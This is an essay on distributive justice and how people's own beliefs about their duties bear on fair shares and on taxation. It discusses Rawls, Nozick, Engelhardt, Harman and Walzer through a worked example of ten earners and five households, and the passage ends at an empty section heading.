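# Fair Distribution and People's Own Beliefs About What They Owe Others

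## The question, its terms and a worked example

Distributive justice is the part of moral and political philosophy concerned with how income, wealth, taxes and the other benefits and burdens of living together should be divided among people. Much of its literature is about whether people should have equal shares, shares according to need or work, or whatever free exchange produces. Philosophers also disagree about how far the answer depends on people's own outlook. Some hold that a fair share depends in part on whether people willingly accept duties to one another. Others hold that fair shares stay the same whatever anyone believes, so the state may tax people who sincerely think they owe nothing.

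In January 2024 Marlene Engelhorn, an heir to the fortune of the German chemical company BASF, wrote to 10,000 randomly chosen Austrians, seeking fifty people to decide what to do with €25 million of her money. Austria had abolished its inheritance tax in 2008, and Engelhorn had spent three years campaigning for European governments to tax the rich. She told Beery (2024), in *This Austrian Heiress Wants to Redistribute Millions of Dollars*, that "since I won't be taxed quickly, I will have to redistribute it". The fifty met over six weekends and settled on nearly 80 donations, including six-figure sums for charities that run women's refuges and homeless shelters (The Irish Times, 2024).

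Nobody made Engelhorn give her money away. A second heir with the same €25 million might think about it and conclude that the money is hers and that she owes strangers none of it. Does she owe it anyway? If she does, may the Austrian state take it from her? And if a tax took the same sum from both women, would the result be as fair as if both had given it gladly? These questions can have different answers, though people tend to answer them together, and much of the philosophical argument is about where the answers differ.

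### Fair shares

Distributive fairness, or distributive justice, means that people have the benefits and burdens they ought to have. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Distributive Justice*, a society cannot avoid taking a position on it. Laws affect who has what, so a government that leaves the tax code alone because citizens disagree about fairness still favours one distribution over others.

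The most widely discussed principle comes from the American philosopher John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). His difference principle says that social and economic inequalities are just only if they are "to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged members of society". It ranks below equal basic liberties and fair equality of opportunity. Rawls does not allow either of these to be traded for higher incomes, even for the poor. The least advantaged are a group, not the single poorest person, and for this principle Rawls measures their position by income and wealth, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Distributive Justice* explains. In a society with two groups of equal size, imagine that everyone gets 50 under equal pay. Higher pay for the more productive group leads its members to work more, and they get 90 while the others get 60. The difference principle favours this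 change because the worse-off gain 10. It rules out a further change that gives the productive group 120 but leaves the others with 58. If the productive group would do the extra work for no extra pay, however, everyone could have 75, and only equality would satisfy the principle. Rawls meant the principle for a society's public rules, such as its tax law, and not for individuals' decisions under those rules.

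### Justice, charity and force

To get from a principle for shares to what each person should do, philosophers turn to duties, and they usually sort duties to help others into two kinds. A duty of justice is something one person owes another, who can demand it. A duty of charity (many writers prefer "beneficence") is a duty to help that no particular person can demand. In the words of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Justice*, "we demand justice, but we beg for charity or forgiveness". John Stuart Mill drew the same distinction in *Utilitarianism* (1863). He thought that we are bound to be charitable, but not towards any definite person or at any set time, and so "no one has a moral right to our generosity or beneficence".

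The two usually differ in another way, which matters more for tax. According to Valentini's *Social Samaritan Justice*, others may enforce a duty of justice without wronging the person they compel, whereas forcing someone to be charitable always does that person some wrong, though a weightier consideration may outweigh it. Valentini begins with Hurricane Sandy, which struck the east coast of the United States in October 2012. On Staten Island, Glenda Moore's car got stuck in the storm and the current pulled her two small sons away. She knocked on several doors, but nobody helped, and the boys died. New York law does not require people to help strangers, so prosecutors could not charge the neighbours. Three months later, Congress set aside $51 billion of tax revenue for Sandy's victims. The law thus made people help through their taxes but let them choose whether to help someone at their door.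 Valentini argues that this double standard is unjustified, and that fellow citizens owe each other both kinds of help as a matter of justice unless the needy person has been reckless.

Not everyone accepts that justice is enforceable and beneficence is not, which Barrett's *Social Beneficence* counts among the common assumptions of political philosophy. There are respectable reasons to qualify it. Parents ought to treat their children fairly when they hand out presents, but no one may force them to. An extreme emergency may also justify forcing people to do more than justice requires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats both cases as rare exceptions. Mill's view is harder to reconcile with the assumption, because he held that it is part of the idea of any duty, including charity, that others may exact it "as one exacts a debt". But he counted public disapproval and a bad conscience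 as ways of exacting a duty, and he allowed that there might be good reasons for the law not to enforce it.

Voluntary redistribution means transfers to the worse off that givers could refuse without legal penalty. Coerced redistribution means transfers to the worse off that the law enforces, chiefly through tax. Both terms describe how the money is transferred and leave open what sort of duty, if any, the giver has. Engelhorn gave voluntarily, yet she called it "a systemic failure" that she had the money at all, so her gift looks less like charity than like returning something that belonged to others. Valentini points out in *Justice, Charity, and Disaster Relief* that charity means helping people out of what is rightfully one's own. We therefore need to know what justice assigns to whom before we can tell whether a donation is charity or payment of what the giver already owed.

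### Believing, accepting and acting

"She thinks she ought to help" can mean several things. Believing a duty is thinking that one has it. Accepting it is taking it on as one's own, for example by allowing for it when planning what to spend and regarding a complaint as fair when one falls short. Acting on it is being moved to do what it requires. A person can believe a duty without accepting it, as when someone agrees that people on good salaries ought to give away a tenth but never applies this to their own salary. A person can also accept a duty and fail to act on it, through weakness or disorganisation. And people often do what a duty requires without believing in it, because the tax office will fine them otherwise or because a colleague is holding out a collection tin.

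What people pay is therefore an unreliable guide to what they believe. In 2017 the Norwegian government responded to criticism of its tax cuts by opening a scheme through which anyone could pay extra. The scheme had raised the equivalent of $1,325, in a country of 5.3 million people, when Accounting Today's *'Voluntary tax' plan fails miserably in Norway, as expected* reported on it. Jonas Gahr Støre, the wealthy Labour politician then challenging for the premiership, had complained that his own tax had gone down, but he declined to make up the difference. He could consistently think that the law should make everyone in his position pay more and that he had no duty to pay more by himself, though perhaps there was some hypocrisy too. His party dismissed the scheme as an election stunt, which gave its supporters another reason not to contribute, whatever they thought they owed.

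Burleigh (2026), in *120 millionaires have signed a letter begging the British government to tax them more*, reported that 120 millionaires wrote to the British prime minister in July 2026 asking for higher taxes. Their letter is also evidence of what they want the law to be, but not of what each of them would think they owed if the law stayed as it was. Engelhorn is unusual in having stated a view on both.

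### Ten earners and five households

Real cases mix all this together, so an artificial example with simple numbers helps. Ten earners have 100 each. Five households in the same society are each 20 short of what they need, through no fault of their own or the earners'. The total shortfall is 100, or 10 per earner. All ten earners can afford this equally well, and all came by their money lawfully. The duty in question is to pay that 10.

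| Earner | Attitude to the duty | Pays with no tax in place |
|---|---|---|
| First to seventh | Accept it and act on it | 10 each |
| Eighth | Will pay, but only if sure that all the others will | Nothing |
| Ninth | Accepts it, never gets round to paying | Nothing |
| Tenth | Sincerely denies having it | Nothing |

Voluntary giving raises 70. Split evenly, that gives each household 14 of the 20 it lacks. The seven could make up the rest, but then each would pay about 14.3 instead of 10, while three equally rich people would pay nothing. A tax of 10 on every earner raises the full 100 and leaves each with 90. For simplicity, we assume that the tax costs nothing to collect and that nobody works less because of it.

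The three who do not pay are hard to tell apart from outside, since each has 100 in the bank and has sent nothing. The ninth forgot, so a reminder or a form that set up the payment automatically might be enough to bring the total to 80. The eighth supports the cause but wants to know that the others are paying, and so would still be waiting for the tenth. The tenth has considered the matter and believes that she does not owe the money, and the example assumes that she is sincere. A tax takes 10 from each of the ten, including the seven who were going to pay anyway.

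### Three claims about belief and fairness

The objection that taxing the tenth earner would be wrong because she does not accept the duty might rest on any of the following claims, or on two at once.

- (a) **Duty.** What a person owes depends on what that person believes or accepts.
- (b) **Fairness.** Which distributions are fair depends on how people are motivated.
- (c) **Force.** What the state may force a person to pay depends on what that person accepts.

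People often move too hastily from (a) to (c), arguing that she does not think she owes it, so she does not owe it, so nobody may make her pay. The first step relies on claim (a). The second needs the further premise that the state may compel people only to do what they already owe, which anyone who accepts enforceable help in emergencies has denied. The opposite inference, from "she owes it" to "so we may take it", is equally hasty because it assumes that every debt of this kind is enforceable.

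Someone could accept claim (a) without the other claims. They might think that duties to help strangers arise only when a person takes them on, so that the seven owe 10 each and the tenth owes nothing. They might judge the fairness of holdings by how people acquired them, as the libertarian Robert Nozick did, regardless of motives. And they might still support the tax because they think the serious need of five households justifies taking 10 from a woman who does not owe it. Against (a), Valentini gives the case of a car accident in which several drivers are at fault. The victim has a right to compensation before the drivers, or a court, have worked out who pays how much, and the drivers cannot cancel that right by failing to agree. This suggests that a duty can exist before anybody has recognised it and divided it up. The case applies less clearly to the tenth earner, since the drivers caused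 the injury and she did not cause anyone's shortage. People sometimes confuse (a) with the weaker claim that the tenth earner is not to blame for withholding money she honestly thinks is hers. That claim may be right, but she could still owe the money.

To isolate (b), compare two societies in which ten earners end up with 90 each and five households with 20 each. In the first, all ten earners gave willingly. In the second, a tax took the money from them and they resented it. If fairness depends only on who has what, the two societies are equally fair. Someone who holds (b) can say that the second falls short because its members have the wrong attitude to one another, even though their shares are right. The same issue arises with pay. For the two groups described earlier, a gap of 90 to 60 satisfies the difference principle if the productive group will not do the extra work without it, but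 not if they would do it for 75. The philosopher G. A. Cohen concluded that justice requires a change in people's outlook as well as in their laws. Holding (b) does not make duties optional, since a person who holds it can also think that the resentful earners each owed 10 all along and that the state was right to collect it.

Someone who holds only (c) thinks the tenth earner is mistaken. She owes the 10, and the distribution is unfair until the households get it, whatever she or anyone else thinks or feels. Yet the state may not take it from her, because (on this view) it needs a justification for using force that she could accept, and it has none. It isn't strange in itself that the law may not enforce a real debt. If I promise to help a friend move house, my friend has a right to my help, and Valentini counts rights of that sort among those that nobody may rightfully enforce. But the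 reason (c) gives for the limit is peculiar, because it protects the tenth earner on the basis of what she thinks and doesn't protect the ninth, who has the same 100 in the bank and agrees that he ought to pay.

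## The view that people owe only what they have agreed to give

Libertarians can object to the tax without treating the ninth earner worse than the tenth. The ninth thinks he ought to pay and the tenth thinks she need not, but neither has agreed to pay. On the libertarian view, a duty to provide for other people becomes enforceable only when someone agrees to provide for them, and a private opinion that one ought to do so is not an agreement, so nobody may collect the tax from either earner.

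The case for this view begins with how contracts work. Suppose a woman signs up to pay 10 a year into a relief fund and then stops. The fund can justify collecting by her own decision, since she knew the terms and could have said no. Nobody has to work out whether her moral opinions are correct. If she never signed, the fund's managers can point only to the households' need and to their own belief that need creates a debt, which is exactly what she disputes. On this view, only duties to provide for others depend on consent. People have a duty not to hit, rob or cheat others whether or not they agree to it, and anyone who breaks it owes compensation. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick (1974) drew the political conclusion that the state may protect people from force, theft and fraud and may enforce contracts, but may not compel some citizens to aid others.

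Nozick did not deny that people ought to help others. In *Invariances* (2001) he divided ethics into layers, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* explains. The first layer is respect for people's negative rights, or rights against interference, and it is the only layer that a society may make mandatory. So on his view the tenth earner may be acting badly when she keeps her 10, but that gives nobody else a right to the money.

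### How a holding becomes just

Nozick called his account of distributive justice the entitlement theory. It has three parts, none of which he worked out in detail. A principle of acquisition covers how someone can come to own what nobody owned before. A principle of transfer covers sales, gifts and bequests, and excludes theft and fraud. A principle of rectification covers what to do about holdings that result from violations of the other two. If everyone holds only what came to them in these ways, the distribution is just, however much or little each person has.

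Nozick's slogan for the theory was "From each as they choose, to each as they are chosen." He compared just transfers to valid steps in logic, which always lead from true premises to true conclusions. The comparison fails in one respect, which he used to clarify the theory. A conclusion is true if someone could have derived it validly from truths, but a thief does not own the loot just because the victims could have given it to him. Ownership depends on what actually happened. If one person has ten and another has five, and they swap places, someone who looks only at the shape of the distribution sees no difference, though the swap may have been a robbery.

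On this theory, which distribution is just therefore depends on what people are willing to give. If seven earners give 10 each, it is just for each household to receive 14 of the 20 it lacks. If nine had given, the just amount would have been 18, and if none had given, it would have been zero. None of these outcomes is fairer than another, because there is no separate standard for what the households ought to have had. People's reasons for giving don't matter either. An earner who donates to impress a neighbour transfers the money as validly as one who cares about the households, although Nozick admitted that he would find it disturbing if people's reasons for transferring things were always irrational or arbitrary.

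Two parts of the theory limit what owners may do, whether or not they consent. The first is a condition that Nozick adapted from John Locke: nobody may take permanent ownership of an unowned thing if this leaves others, who can no longer use it, worse off than before. If all but one of the water holes in a desert dry up, the owner of the remaining one may not charge whatever he likes, and the owner of an island may not order a shipwrecked sailor off it. Nozick thought free markets would not break this condition in practice, because he compared people's position with a very low baseline, roughly life without private ownership. He conceded that the baseline needed more investigation than he gave it. Five households that are each 20 short would probably get nothing under this condition.

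Rectification could matter much more. Nozick asked how far back one must go to undo past injustices, and what people owe when the wrongdoers and victims are long dead, but he knew of no thorough treatment of these questions. Anyone who uses his theory to defend present fortunes must therefore check how the wealth was acquired and passed on. Marlene Engelhorn received her inheritance by bequest, which is a just transfer only if her family came by the money justly. Nozick would give no weight to her own complaint about inheriting so much. The ten earners got their money lawfully, but that doesn't quite show they got it justly, since laws can permit unjust acquisitions.

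### Wilt Chamberlain and the quarter-dollars

Nozick's main argument against rival theories starts from whichever distribution the reader thinks fairest, such as equal shares. Wilt Chamberlain, a basketball star, then signs a contract that gives him 25 cents from every ticket to his team's home games. Over a season a million people come, and each happily drops a quarter into a box with Chamberlain's name on it. He ends up with $250,000, more than anyone else has. The spectators had a right to their quarters and chose to give them to him, and people who stayed at home still have everything they had before. Nozick argued that if the first distribution was just, the second is too.

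To keep shares equal, a government would have to stop such payments or keep taking the money back. Nozick wrote that a socialist society would have to forbid "capitalist acts between consenting adults". He rejected as unrealistic the reply that people who value equality would freely avoid upsetting it. Everyone would have to want equality more than anything that conflicted with it, know which of their many small decisions would disturb it, and coordinate those decisions with millions of strangers.

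The example shows that equal shares will not stay equal if people may spend them as they please. It is less clear that Chamberlain must keep all $250,000. Suppose the equal society's money had come with a rule from the start that a fifth of all gate receipts goes to the worse off. The same million fans come and pay the same quarters, but Chamberlain gets $200,000 and the worse off get $50,000. Nobody has stopped the fans from doing anything they had a right to do. Nozick partly accepted this point in a footnote, allowing that someone who believes in such background rules might agree with what he says about individual exchanges. He answered that rules which did not grow out of people's voluntary actions need a justification. But the rules of private property also need a justification, since they too constrain people who never agreed to them.

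### Tax and forced labour

Nozick also wrote, "Taxation of earnings from labor is on a par with forced labor". If the tenth earner works forty hours a week for her 100, a tax of 10 takes four hours' pay. Nozick thought this was like making her work those hours for the households. Most people would oppose a law that made everyone work five extra hours a week for the needy, so why do they accept a tax that takes five hours' wages?

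The usual answer is that a tax leaves her more choice than forced labour would. She picks her own job, and if the tax falls only on income above basic needs, she can avoid it by earning no more than that. Nozick replied that forced labour would still be forced labour if she could choose between two tasks, or among many more. As for earning less, he argued that the state has deliberately used the threat of force to limit her options to paying the tax or living at bare subsistence. He then compared a man who enjoys sunsets, which are free, with a man who enjoys films and has to work to buy a ticket, so that only the second is taxed. If the state may not take the first man's leisure to help the needy, Nozick could not see why it may take the second man's ticket money. He concluded that people who have a right to decide what purposes her work will serve have become part-owners of her.

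Philosophers have argued over the comparison ever since. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick* names Edward Feser as the comparison's leading defender and Brian Barry as its leading critic. Nozick himself was unsure whether such a tax is a kind of forced labour or only very like it. His own minimal state raises a problem for the argument, because it may tax citizens to pay for police and courts, including protection for people who never bought it. Nozick's reason was that a state that stops people from enforcing their own rights must compensate them. But this tax also takes the pay for some hours of work. If a good enough reason can justify it, then resembling forced labour is not enough to make a tax for the five households wrong, and we would have to compare the reasons for each tax.

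The comparison also covers only earnings from work, though Nozick thought a fuller discussion would extend it to interest and profits. The second heir did not work for her €25 million, so a tax on it would not take any of her working hours. To object to the tax, a libertarian would have to appeal to the rights of the person who left her the money. Nozick complained that theories of distributive justice cover the right to inherit but neglect the right to bequeath.

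### Whose income it is before tax

The forced-labour comparison and the Chamberlain example both assume that people fully own what they receive before tax. Nozick openly held that "Things come into the world already attached to people having entitlements over them," meaning that whoever makes something, having paid for the materials and help, owns it. If so, a tax takes what belongs to the tenth earner. But if her rightful share was 90 all along, the other 10 was never hers, and handing it over no more means she worked for nothing than handing over the day's takings means a cashier did. The earner's 100 also depends on courts, contracts and a currency that the public maintains. Libertarians can fairly answer that a mechanic who repairs a taxi may send a bill but doesn't acquire a share of the fares. That shows only that providing public services does not automatically make the state a part-owner,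 so Nozick still needed a separate argument that people fully own their pre-tax income.

In his 1975 review of Nozick's book, "Libertarianism Without Foundations", the philosopher Thomas Nagel complained that Nozick "starts from the unargued premise that individuals have certain inviolable rights". Nozick had admitted in his preface that he offered no precise theory of the moral basis of rights, but he did offer the beginnings of one. He argued that a person may reasonably put up with pain now to avoid worse pain later, because the same person bears the burden and gets the benefit. When one person bears the burden and another benefits, no larger social being comes out ahead. Using people in this way, Nozick argued, fails to respect the fact that each of them is a separate person with only one life.

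This is a serious argument, but it does not establish its conclusion. Rawls began from the same thought about separate persons, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, and used it to support principles that everyone would accept under suitable conditions, including the difference principle. Also, even if a benefit to the households cannot outweigh a loss to the tenth earner, it does not follow that whoever imposes the loss wrongs her. Nozick believed both claims without clearly separating them.

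The libertarian Mark Friedman replies to Nagel in *ASU Turns Forty, and Thomas Nagel Recants…Sort Of*. He writes that every argument has to start somewhere, and that Nozick's starting point has an explanation behind it: because people are rational agents, we may not treat them merely as means. Nagel later moved some way towards Nozick. In 1995 he defended inviolable rights over speech and sexuality, and in a foreword to the anniversary edition of Nozick's book he called its account of how rights work fundamentally important. He still refused to count an unlimited right to acquire and dispose of property among them. Friedman finds this arbitrary, arguing that if respect for people's autonomy protects a bigot's speech, it should also protect a decent person's decisions about money. The difference is probably that nobody else has a claim to the bigot's opinions, whereas the argument about money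 is over whether other people have a claim to it. Friedman's challenge is strong only for someone who already agrees that pre-tax income belongs to the person who earned it.

### Misfortune and unfairness

H. Tristram Engelhardt Jr., an American physician and philosopher, reached similar conclusions by arguing from moral disagreement. His *The Foundations of Bioethics* (1986) comes closest to the claim that fair provision depends on the duties people have accepted. Some people are born with serious diseases and some are born destitute. In *Freedom and Moral Diversity*, Engelhardt (1997) attributed such differences to what he called the natural and social lotteries. He thought that losing either lottery is unfortunate, but that this does not make it unfair. On his view, a child with leukaemia has had terrible luck, but that alone does not mean anyone owes the child anything. The philosopher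 David Enoch, whom Epstein (2007) quotes, argues instead that we are not entitled to what we get from these lotteries and that the state should compensate for the differences.

Engelhardt thought no secular argument could settle such a dispute. People start from different moral premises, and anyone who tries to prove one set correct ends up assuming what the other side rejects. If they still want to act together without force, their authority can come only from one another's permission. According to Rasmussen, Iltis and Cherry (2015), in *At the Foundations of Bioethics and Biopolitics*, this makes secular morality libertarian "by default" for Engelhardt, whether or not anyone prizes liberty. He was an Orthodox Christian who thought secular morality permits deeply sinful acts, so he could think it wrong for a person to refuse to do something even though no one may force them to do it.

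Weiner (1997) explains in *Beyond forbearance as the moral foundation for a health care system* that the principle of permission gives everyone a basic right against force they have not consented to, but no basic right to assistance. Health care is a clear case of assistance because it takes other people's work and goods. In *Rights to health care*, Engelhardt denied that there is a basic human right even to a decent minimum of it. People have to create such rights by agreement. For example, two towns might each have a patient who needs the same expensive cancer treatment. The residents of the first town have all joined a fund that promises treatment to its members, while nobody in the second has agreed to anything. If both patients go untreated, the first has suffered an injustice and the second only a misfortune.

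Engelhardt used this reasoning against President Bill Clinton's 1993 health plan, which would have guaranteed all Americans a basic package of care, required them to contribute to it, and forbidden them to buy better basic care. He was willing to consider vouchers or cash accounts for the poor, assuming the money came from a legitimate source.

*Secularism, postmodernity and justice in healthcare in Engelhardt* objects that Engelhardt denies the state any moral duty to play a role in health care. He could reply that a state may acquire such a duty if people agree to give it one. A harder problem is that disagreement about justice extends to property. The patient in the second town never agreed to the rules that make the medicine the pharmacist's, yet the police will enforce those rules if she takes it. Engelhardt could say that she is the one using force, but this is true only if the medicine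 rightfully belongs to the pharmacist, and he would need to explain why her permission matters less than the tenth earner's. Hardly any national programme could meet his demand for real agreement either, because a majority vote does not supply the permission of the people who lost it. He recognised that his view makes it difficult to justify any taxation.

### Giving under compulsion

Opponents of redistribution sometimes add that forced giving has no moral worth for the giver. They say a tax turns generosity into compliance and takes away a chance to do good. They are partly right, because nobody deserves praise for generosity when an employer deducts tax from their pay. But the tax exists to get the households their share, not to improve the earners' characters, and the money buys just as much food if the taxpayer resents paying it. If the lack of moral worth were a decisive objection,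 it would also count against courts that make people pay their debts. Compulsion doesn't destroy good motives either. Most people would not steal even if the law allowed it, and the seven willing earners would still be willing under a tax, with 90 left each to be generous with.

Nozick also asked why a country with a compulsory welfare scheme may let the tenth earner emigrate to escape it but will not let her stay and opt out, when the households lose her 10 either way. He suggested that the scheme's supporters may want everyone who lives among them to care enough to contribute. They would then have to believe that forcing people to help makes those people feel more fraternal, or at least that knowing a neighbour is refusing causes bad feeling. The second belief is more plausible, and it gives a reason for the tax that doesn't depend on improving the tenth earner.

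### What the ten earners may agree to

If all ten earners hold their 100 justly in Nozick's sense, he would call the result of voluntary giving just, even though it leaves each household 6 short. He would call the tax unjust, even though the same shares would be just if all ten had given freely. The tax also takes money from the seven without their permission, though they may not mind.

Agreements could bring in more than 70 without breaking Engelhardt's rules. The ninth earner could sign a form that lets the fund collect 10 from him every year. He would then owe the money by contract, whether he remembered it or not. The seven could sign as well. No contract can assure the eighth that everyone will pay while the tenth refuses. But if the eighth settled for an agreement that bound the seven and the ninth, nine earners would pay 90 and each household would receive 18. Any of the nine could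 choose to give more. If none did, each household would still be 2 short, which Engelhardt would call unfortunate but not unfair.

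## The view that fairness rests on what a group has agreed or believes

Engelhardt asked for actual permission, such as a signature on the relief fund's form, but few of the duties people recognise begin that way. People rely on each other to queue, or to help a neighbour whose pipes have burst, and complain when someone doesn't, even though nobody has signed anything. Gilbert Harman and Michael Walzer each built a theory on shared attitudes like these. On both theories, what people owe depends on what they think or intend as a group.

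### Harman's implicit agreement

Harman, an American philosopher, argued in "Moral Relativism Defended" (1975) that it makes sense to say someone ought to do something only in relation to an agreement. He compared calling an action wrong with calling a dog large. A dog may be large compared with chihuahuas but not compared with dogs in general, and it makes no sense to ask whether it is large without some comparison in mind. By an agreement, Harman meant that each member of a group intends to follow certain principles, on the understanding that the others intend to follow them too. The agreement doesn't have to be stated or begin on a particular date. In *Justice and Moral Bargaining* (1983), he borrowed David Hume's example of two people rowing a boat. Each adjusts to the other until they row at the same rate, usually somewhere between the rates they would have chosen for themselves.

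The theory covers only judgments that a person ought to do something, or that it was right or wrong of them to do it. Harman called these inner judgments, and they don't include calling a person evil or an institution unjust. His best-known example is a contented employee of Murder, Incorporated, who has orders to kill a bank manager, Bernard J. Ortcutt. The employee grew up respecting the "family" and despising everyone else, and moral arguments for sparing Ortcutt would only amuse him. Harman thought we can call this man a criminal, send the police after him and say how terrible it is that such killings happen, but that we would be misusing language if we said he ought not to kill Ortcutt.

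On this analysis, saying that the killer ought to stop implies that he has a reason to stop. Harman openly assumed that a person's reasons must come from that person's own goals, desires or intentions. The killer has none that would lead him to spare Ortcutt, so the judgment implies something false. Harman wrote such judgments as a four-place relation, Ought(A, D, C, M). It means that if person A has motives M, then given considerations C, D is the act A has the best reasons to do. He then proposed, as a hypothesis he could not prove, that in moral judgments M consists of intentions to keep an agreement. Much depends on his assumption about where reasons come from. Followers of Immanuel Kant hold instead that reason alone can move anyone to act morally. If they are right, the killer has a reason to spare Ortcutt and is ignoring it.

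The philosopher Loren Lomasky, in *Harman's Moral Relativism* (1979), gave a simpler explanation of why the judgment "he ought not to kill Ortcutt" sounds odd. Saying this to the killer is pointless because he won't listen. But it makes perfect sense to say it to an earnest Kantian who worries that the killer should keep his promise to do the job. Lomasky was probably right about the language, though Harman could give up that part of his case and still hold that someone whom no moral consideration could move has no reason to be moral.

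### Why harming seems worse than failing to help

Harman's evidence for an agreement is a puzzle about ordinary morality. A doctor has five patients who will die without new organs. Most people think the doctor may not cut up a healthy sixth patient to save them, even though they also think doctors should help as many patients as they can. If morality came from sympathy alone, five deaths should matter more than one. Harman explained the puzzle by proposing that people's duties result from a bargain between the rich and the poor.

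Rich and poor, strong and weak would all gain some safety from a rule against harming others, so all of them could accept it. A rule that everyone must do as much as possible for people in need would help the poor and weak a great deal, but the rich and strong would resist it because they would do most of the helping and get little back. The poor would rather have some help than none, so the two sides would settle on a strong duty not to harm and a weaker duty to help, which is roughly what most people believe in. They wouldn't need to negotiate explicitly, because people can adjust their intentions to what others will put up with, as the rowers do. In the ten-earner society, earners who never expected to be poor might offer 5 each instead of 10, and households with nothing to bargain with would have to take it. Harman said he was explaining this feature of morality, not endorsing it.

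Lomasky asked why self-interested rich people would agree to any duty to help, since even a weak one requires them to give something up. He also reported Christopher New's objection that a strong but poor man has little to gain from a rule against harm, because without it he could rob rich but weak people. Harman answered that the rich can afford armies. Lomasky (1980), in *Relativism and Rights*, replied that the poor have numbers, and that nobody can say in advance which will give more power.

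The doctor's case is a bigger problem for Harman. As Lomasky pointed out, rich and poor people are about equally likely to suffer organ failure, so we should expect them to agree to redistribute organs more readily than income. Under a rule that sacrificed one person to save five, each bargainer would be five times as likely to be saved as to be sacrificed, so people who cared only about their own survival might well accept it. The bargain between rich and poor therefore does not explain the case Harman used to introduce the puzzle, unless the fear of being sacrificed outweighs the better odds.

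Even if the explanation is correct, it may undermine the belief it explains. Someone who learns that the duty to help is weak only because the rich refused to accept a stronger one has a reason to stop treating it as weak. Harman objected that this assumes relativism is false, since a relativist recognises no higher standard that the bargain failed to meet. Lomasky thought this defence circular, because Harman had offered the puzzle as a reason to become a relativist. Harman's partial answer was that people can criticise an agreement using its own principles, and that ours may include one against forcing terms on people in a much weaker position. If it does, our own morality gives us grounds to strengthen the duty to help, though a group without that principle would have no such grounds.

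### A rich person outside the agreement

The tenth earner sincerely denies that she owes the households 10. She can still be part of Harman's agreement, because it consists of intentions, not opinions about right and wrong. He thought many moral disputes are between people who share an agreement but differ over what follows from it. If she helps neighbours in trouble and expects them to help her, but has persuaded herself that these five households are different, she is part of the agreement. She may then be wrong about what it requires, and others can tell her that she ought to pay.

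Suppose instead that nobody's need moves the tenth earner at all. On Harman's theory, she then has no duty to pay, and the others cannot properly say that she ought to pay or that it is wrong of her not to. They can still call her callous and the distribution unjust. They can also tax her, because Harman did not make consent a condition of using force. He observed that people who reject an agreement are outside it, in extreme cases as outlaws or enemies. The members may have rules about how to treat outsiders, but they do not need the outsiders' permission for those rules. For Engelhardt, by contrast, the tax is illegitimate because she has not given permission. Harman's theory leaves open whether the members owe her a justification that she could accept.

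In practice she would be partly inside the agreement, since she presumably keeps to the rules against theft and violence. She could argue that the members have agreed not to harm one another and that a tax harms her. But Harman pointed out, in a reply that Lomasky quotes, that a duty not to harm people does not require avoiding everything that is against their interests. A shopkeeper who raises prices costs customers money without harming them in the relevant sense. The group's understanding determines which losses count as harms, and a group that has paid taxes for generations is unlikely to count a tax of 10 as a harm.

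### Walzer and the meaning of medical care

Walzer, an American political theorist, was more interested in the goods that people distribute than in their motives. In *Spheres of Justice* (1983) he argued that people create goods together and give them shared meanings, and that once we understand what a good means to them, we know who should get it and why. Reiner explains in *Walzer and Justice* (2025) that in present-day societies, for example, love is a good reason for choosing a partner but a corrupt reason for choosing someone for public office. Walzer did not mind if some people had more money and others had more influence or more prizes, but he objected when people used one good to get others it gave them no claim to. George Pullman, who made railway carriages, built a town around his factory and tried to control his workers' lives as well as their work. Walzer used the term complex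 equality for a society in which nobody can dominate others in this way.

Medical care shows how Walzer derived duties from meanings. In a passage quoted in the blog post *Spheres of Justice 5* (2019), he described the social contract as an agreement to decide together which goods a common life needs and then to provide them for one another. Communities have made very different decisions. The ancient Greeks paid for public drama but did little for the poor, and medieval Europeans provided for the soul but not for the body. Americans spend public money on medical research and hospitals, and on care for old and poor people through Medicare and Medicaid. Walzer concluded that they already treat medicine as something people should get because they are ill, and that publicly funded care must be equally available to every citizen. According to *Defining the medical sphere*, he thought Americans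 ought to have something like Britain's National Health Service because their own institutions had already committed them to it.

The argument depends on a society's history, and Walzer accepted that another society might rightly spend its wealth on education, defence or the cure of souls. Engelhardt saw no injustice in the town where nobody had joined a treatment fund, but Walzer would also ask whether the townspeople had built a hospital with common money and then let only some residents use it.

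Appeals to shared meanings can have some effect in politics. Trappenburg (2025), in *Defending the Medical Sphere*, argues that Walzer's book helped preserve medical care according to need while markets spread into much of life between the 1980s and the early 2000s. Some professional norms still disappeared, including the rule that doctors should not advertise. If market pressure can remove a rule like that, it can presumably also change what medicine means to people. A critic who relied only on current meanings would then have less and less to appeal to.

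### Slavery and caste

A whole society may agree on something terrible. Harman imagined two societies with hereditary slavery, which everyone accepts, including the slaves. One also has moral principles that count against slavery, but its members hide the conflict from themselves with a myth that slaves are subhuman. By their own principles, the owners ought to free their slaves. In the other society, nothing in the shared morality counts against slavery. Harman thought we can call that society unjust and say that slavery ought not to exist there, but cannot properly say that it is wrong of the owners to keep slaves.

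Harman thought that a wish for consistency would do a little to change such owners' minds, since it is arbitrary to treat people differently according to whether they were born slave or free. But self-interest and habit might have a stronger influence in the other direction. Slaves, unlike animals, can organise and threaten to rebel, which may make it rational for the owners to accept a wider agreement. This is believable as history, but uncomfortable as an account of what the owners owe. It implies that the slaves' claim on the owners grows as the slaves become more dangerous, and that people too weak to threaten anyone, such as infants or perhaps the five households, must rely on the powerful disliking arbitrary treatment.

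Walzer himself raised the Indian caste system as a hard case. If people of every caste really believe that birth should settle who gets what, then equal shares would violate their understandings and, by his account, would be unjust. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who reviewed *Spheres of Justice* in The New York Review of Books in April 1983, took this as proof of a deep relativism about justice. Walzer complained that Dworkin had given "a very partial account" of his views on caste. He had also allowed in the book that a visitor might try to persuade the villagers that their doctrines are false. And he suspected that members of the lower castes may be angrier than they seem, in which case the principles behind their anger are part of justice in the village too. The point about hidden anger helps only if the villagers merely appear to agree, so it does not help a low-caste woman who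 learned as a child that she deserves her place and still believes it.

Harman's relativism gives outsiders more scope to criticize a society's arrangements than Walzer's does. In *Justice and Moral Bargaining* Harman called justice "entirely conventional", but he held that matching the principles a society accepts does not by itself make its arrangements just, because we can judge another society's institutions by our own principles. He could therefore call the caste system unjust even if every villager approved of it.

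### Dworkin's exchange with Walzer

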